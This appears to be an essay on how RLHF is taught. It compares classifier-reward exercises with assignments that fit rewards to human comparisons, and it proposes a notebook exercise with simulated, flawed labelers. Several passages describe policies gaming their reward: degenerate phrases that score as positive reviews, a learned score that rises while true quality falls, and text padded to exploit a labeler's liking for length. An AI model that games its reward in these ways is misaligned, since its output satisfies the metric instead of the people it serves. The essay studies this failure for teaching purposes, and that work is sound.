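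A slide from PEARLS Lab gives the task of continuing "I loved the book but really hated the movie" as positively as possible. In the ideal continuation, the reviewer says this was only a first impression and explains how they warmed to the film. The exploitative continuation is "Amaze brilliant great yay". A sentiment classifier isn't designed to score the first higher, although only the first turns the opening into a coherent positive review. The slide describes the KL penalty as a partial fix.

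### Whether to call these exercises RLHF

Learners in the online lab on toxicity collect no comparisons and fit no reward model, although the method is introduced as RLHF. They also never encounter disagreement between people about which summary is better.

Calling the exercise RLHF is defensible if the term refers to the algorithm, because a beginner who has trained GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as the reward can later substitute a reward model without changing the rest of the program. arena-in-12-weeks handles this well by first describing the full procedure and then stating that a fixed scoring function replaces the learned reward model.

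The simplification also has practical advantages. A classifier labels text for free in a fraction of a second, and it always gives the same text the same score. In trlX's *Examples*, a collection for another training library, a shortest-path task with a known score runs on an ordinary processor with a model of about a million parameters. The example that uses a reward model trained on human comparisons is set up for eight high-end GPUs, including one for the reward model, though much of that hardware is needed because the policy is larger.

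A classifier reward also makes debugging easier, because a learner can type in a sentence and check its score before training starts. If the average reward then fails to rise, the problem is probably in the generation or the update.

The name is misleading because learners never see how human preferences become a reward, only what happens after that step. The evaluation can hide this omission. The toxicity lab and the Hugging Face notebook each measure improvement with the classifier that supplied the reward, so a higher score shows that training worked, but not that people would prefer the new text. *Homework 2* goes further and treats the classifier as ground truth. By that standard, "to good to good" counts as an excellent review rather than as evidence that the policy exploited the classifier.

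"Reinforcement learning with a classifier reward" describes these exercises more accurately. *Homework 2* partly makes up for the missing stage with a separate exercise in which students inspect Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. But the film-review exercise doesn't use those comparisons, so students don't see how people's choices affect a policy.

### Exercises that include comparisons

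Stanford's *CS 234* (2025) has an assignment on learning a reward from preferences, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Students first train the robot with PPO on a hand-written reward and discuss how such rewards can go wrong. They then watch five pairs of clips from a supplied preference dataset, estimate how often they agree with the recorded choices, and say whether they would trust a reward learned from those choices. After that, they fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, use it to train the robot with PPO, and plot the learned reward against the hand-written one. Finally, they train on the preference data with DPO.

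One question is whether enough preference pairs could recover the original reward. They can't recover all of it, because adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 200 to each of two 200-step clips and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Adding a constant to every answer's score is harmless for a language model, but adding a constant to every step's reward in Hopper can change the best behaviour. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a policy that stays up for 500 steps collects 500 extra points, while one that falls after 100 steps collects only 100. A large enough constant would make standing still more valuable than hopping forward and risking a fall.

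In the Stanford assignment, students judge somebody else's labels. An open RLHF program for Atari games and simple control tasks instead lets one person supply all the comparisons. It has a labeling page, a reward model and a training program, and it pauses until each batch of labels is ready. The developers first tried it on CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. After one round of labels, the pole stayed up but the cart drifted to the left. After another round, the cart drifted only slightly. Labeling and training together took less than 30 minutes.

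CartPole's usual reward is 1 for every step until the episode ends, so it gives no direct credit for staying near the centre. The developers preferred a centred cart and could express this by choosing between clips, without rewriting the reward. The method was less successful on harder games. In Donkey Kong the agent got stuck on its way to the first ladder, and in Pong it missed balls in the top half of the screen. The developers think more training would probably have helped.

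*Training from Rollouts* (2026), a Calvin University class handout, also teaches comparisons, but without having students train a model. It presents four attempts to find the population of Grand Rapids, Michigan. One confidently states 200,000 without searching, while another searches five times and reports the correct figure, about 198,000. Students rank the attempts as a human rater might, then score them by whether the answer is verifiably correct. The handout warns that raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a messy correct one, which would violate premise 4.

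A method can use comparison data without treating it as comparisons. For example, one option in trlX labels every chosen answer +1 and every rejected answer −1, so the better of two harmful answers gets the same label as the better of two excellent ones.

### A proposed exercise

None of these exercises lets learners violate the assumptions about preferences one at a time. The following proposal would let them do this by adding a reward model to the film-review notebook. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* is a small precedent. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to labels from a hidden rule that ranks correctness and safety above length.

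The learner has the reference policy write two completions for each of 20,000 openings. A program acts as a hidden labeler. It computes *s*, each completion's log odds of being positive, and chooses A over B with probability σ(s_A − s_B). The learner fits a reward model to 90% of the choices and keeps the rest for testing. The learner then trains one policy directly on the log odds and another on the reward model, using the same starting point and KL penalty for both. The learner should use several random seeds, compare the policies at equal divergence, and read samples from both.

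At first, the policy trained on choices should gain nearly as much true reward as the other policy. With longer training or a weaker penalty, its learned score should keep rising after its true reward starts to fall. This baseline run therefore tests premise 5, validity beyond the compared answers. The next four runs each change only the labeler, except that the last also makes one adjustment to the completions.

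To simulate cyclic preferences, the learner sorts the completions by log odds into three equal groups: glowing, lukewarm and negative. The labeler prefers glowing to lukewarm, lukewarm to negative, and negative to glowing, each 70% of the time, and chooses at random between completions in the same group. As with the earlier 70% cycle, the reward model should score the three groups about equally, which would leave the trained policy about as positive as the reference policy. Any large shift would come from noise in the fit, and rescaling the rewards to a fixed spread could amplify that noise.

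*Errors that depend on difficulty.* The labeler again prefers positive completions, but its errors are four times as large for openings of five to seven tokens as for shorter ones. When the true gap is 2, it picks the better completion 88% of the time after a short opening and 62% after a long one. The learned gaps for long openings should therefore shrink to about a quarter of their true size. With β at 1, a true gap of 2 would multiply the odds of the better completion by 7.4 after a short opening and by 1.6 after a long one. The policy trained on choices should improve less on long openings than the policy trained directly on the classifier.

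The simplest way to get a second classifier that disagrees with the first is to swap the first one's outputs. In this example, 60% of the choices come from labelers who value positivity at half the log odds, and 40% come from labelers who value negativity at the full log odds. As in the earlier case of a mild majority and a strong minority, the pooled choices can favour the answer with the lower average utility. The pooled labelers choose the more positive completion 54% of the time when the log odds differ by 4, but only 48% when they differ by 1. If many pairs contain one clearly positive and one clearly negative completion, the reward model should mildly favour positivity and training should lower average utility. Even a mild preference matters when the penalty is weak. When the log odds differ by a very large amount, the pooled share approaches 60%, which corresponds to a difference in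 learned reward of about 0.41. With β at 0.2, that difference multiplies the odds of the positive completion by 7.6.

The notebook sets the length of each completion at random, so a policy can't exploit a preference for long text. To simulate a labeler who rewards length, the learner instead cuts each completion at its first full stop, with a limit of 40 tokens, and adds 0.3 per token to the labeler's score. Ten extra tokens then outweigh a sentiment gap of 2. The reward model should predict the held-out choices well, because the labeler is consistent. During training, sentences should grow towards the limit, and the policy's text should become less positive than the baseline policy's at the same divergence. New choices from the same labeler would still favour the long sentences, so the learner would notice the fault only by checking the classifier's score separately or by reading the reviews.
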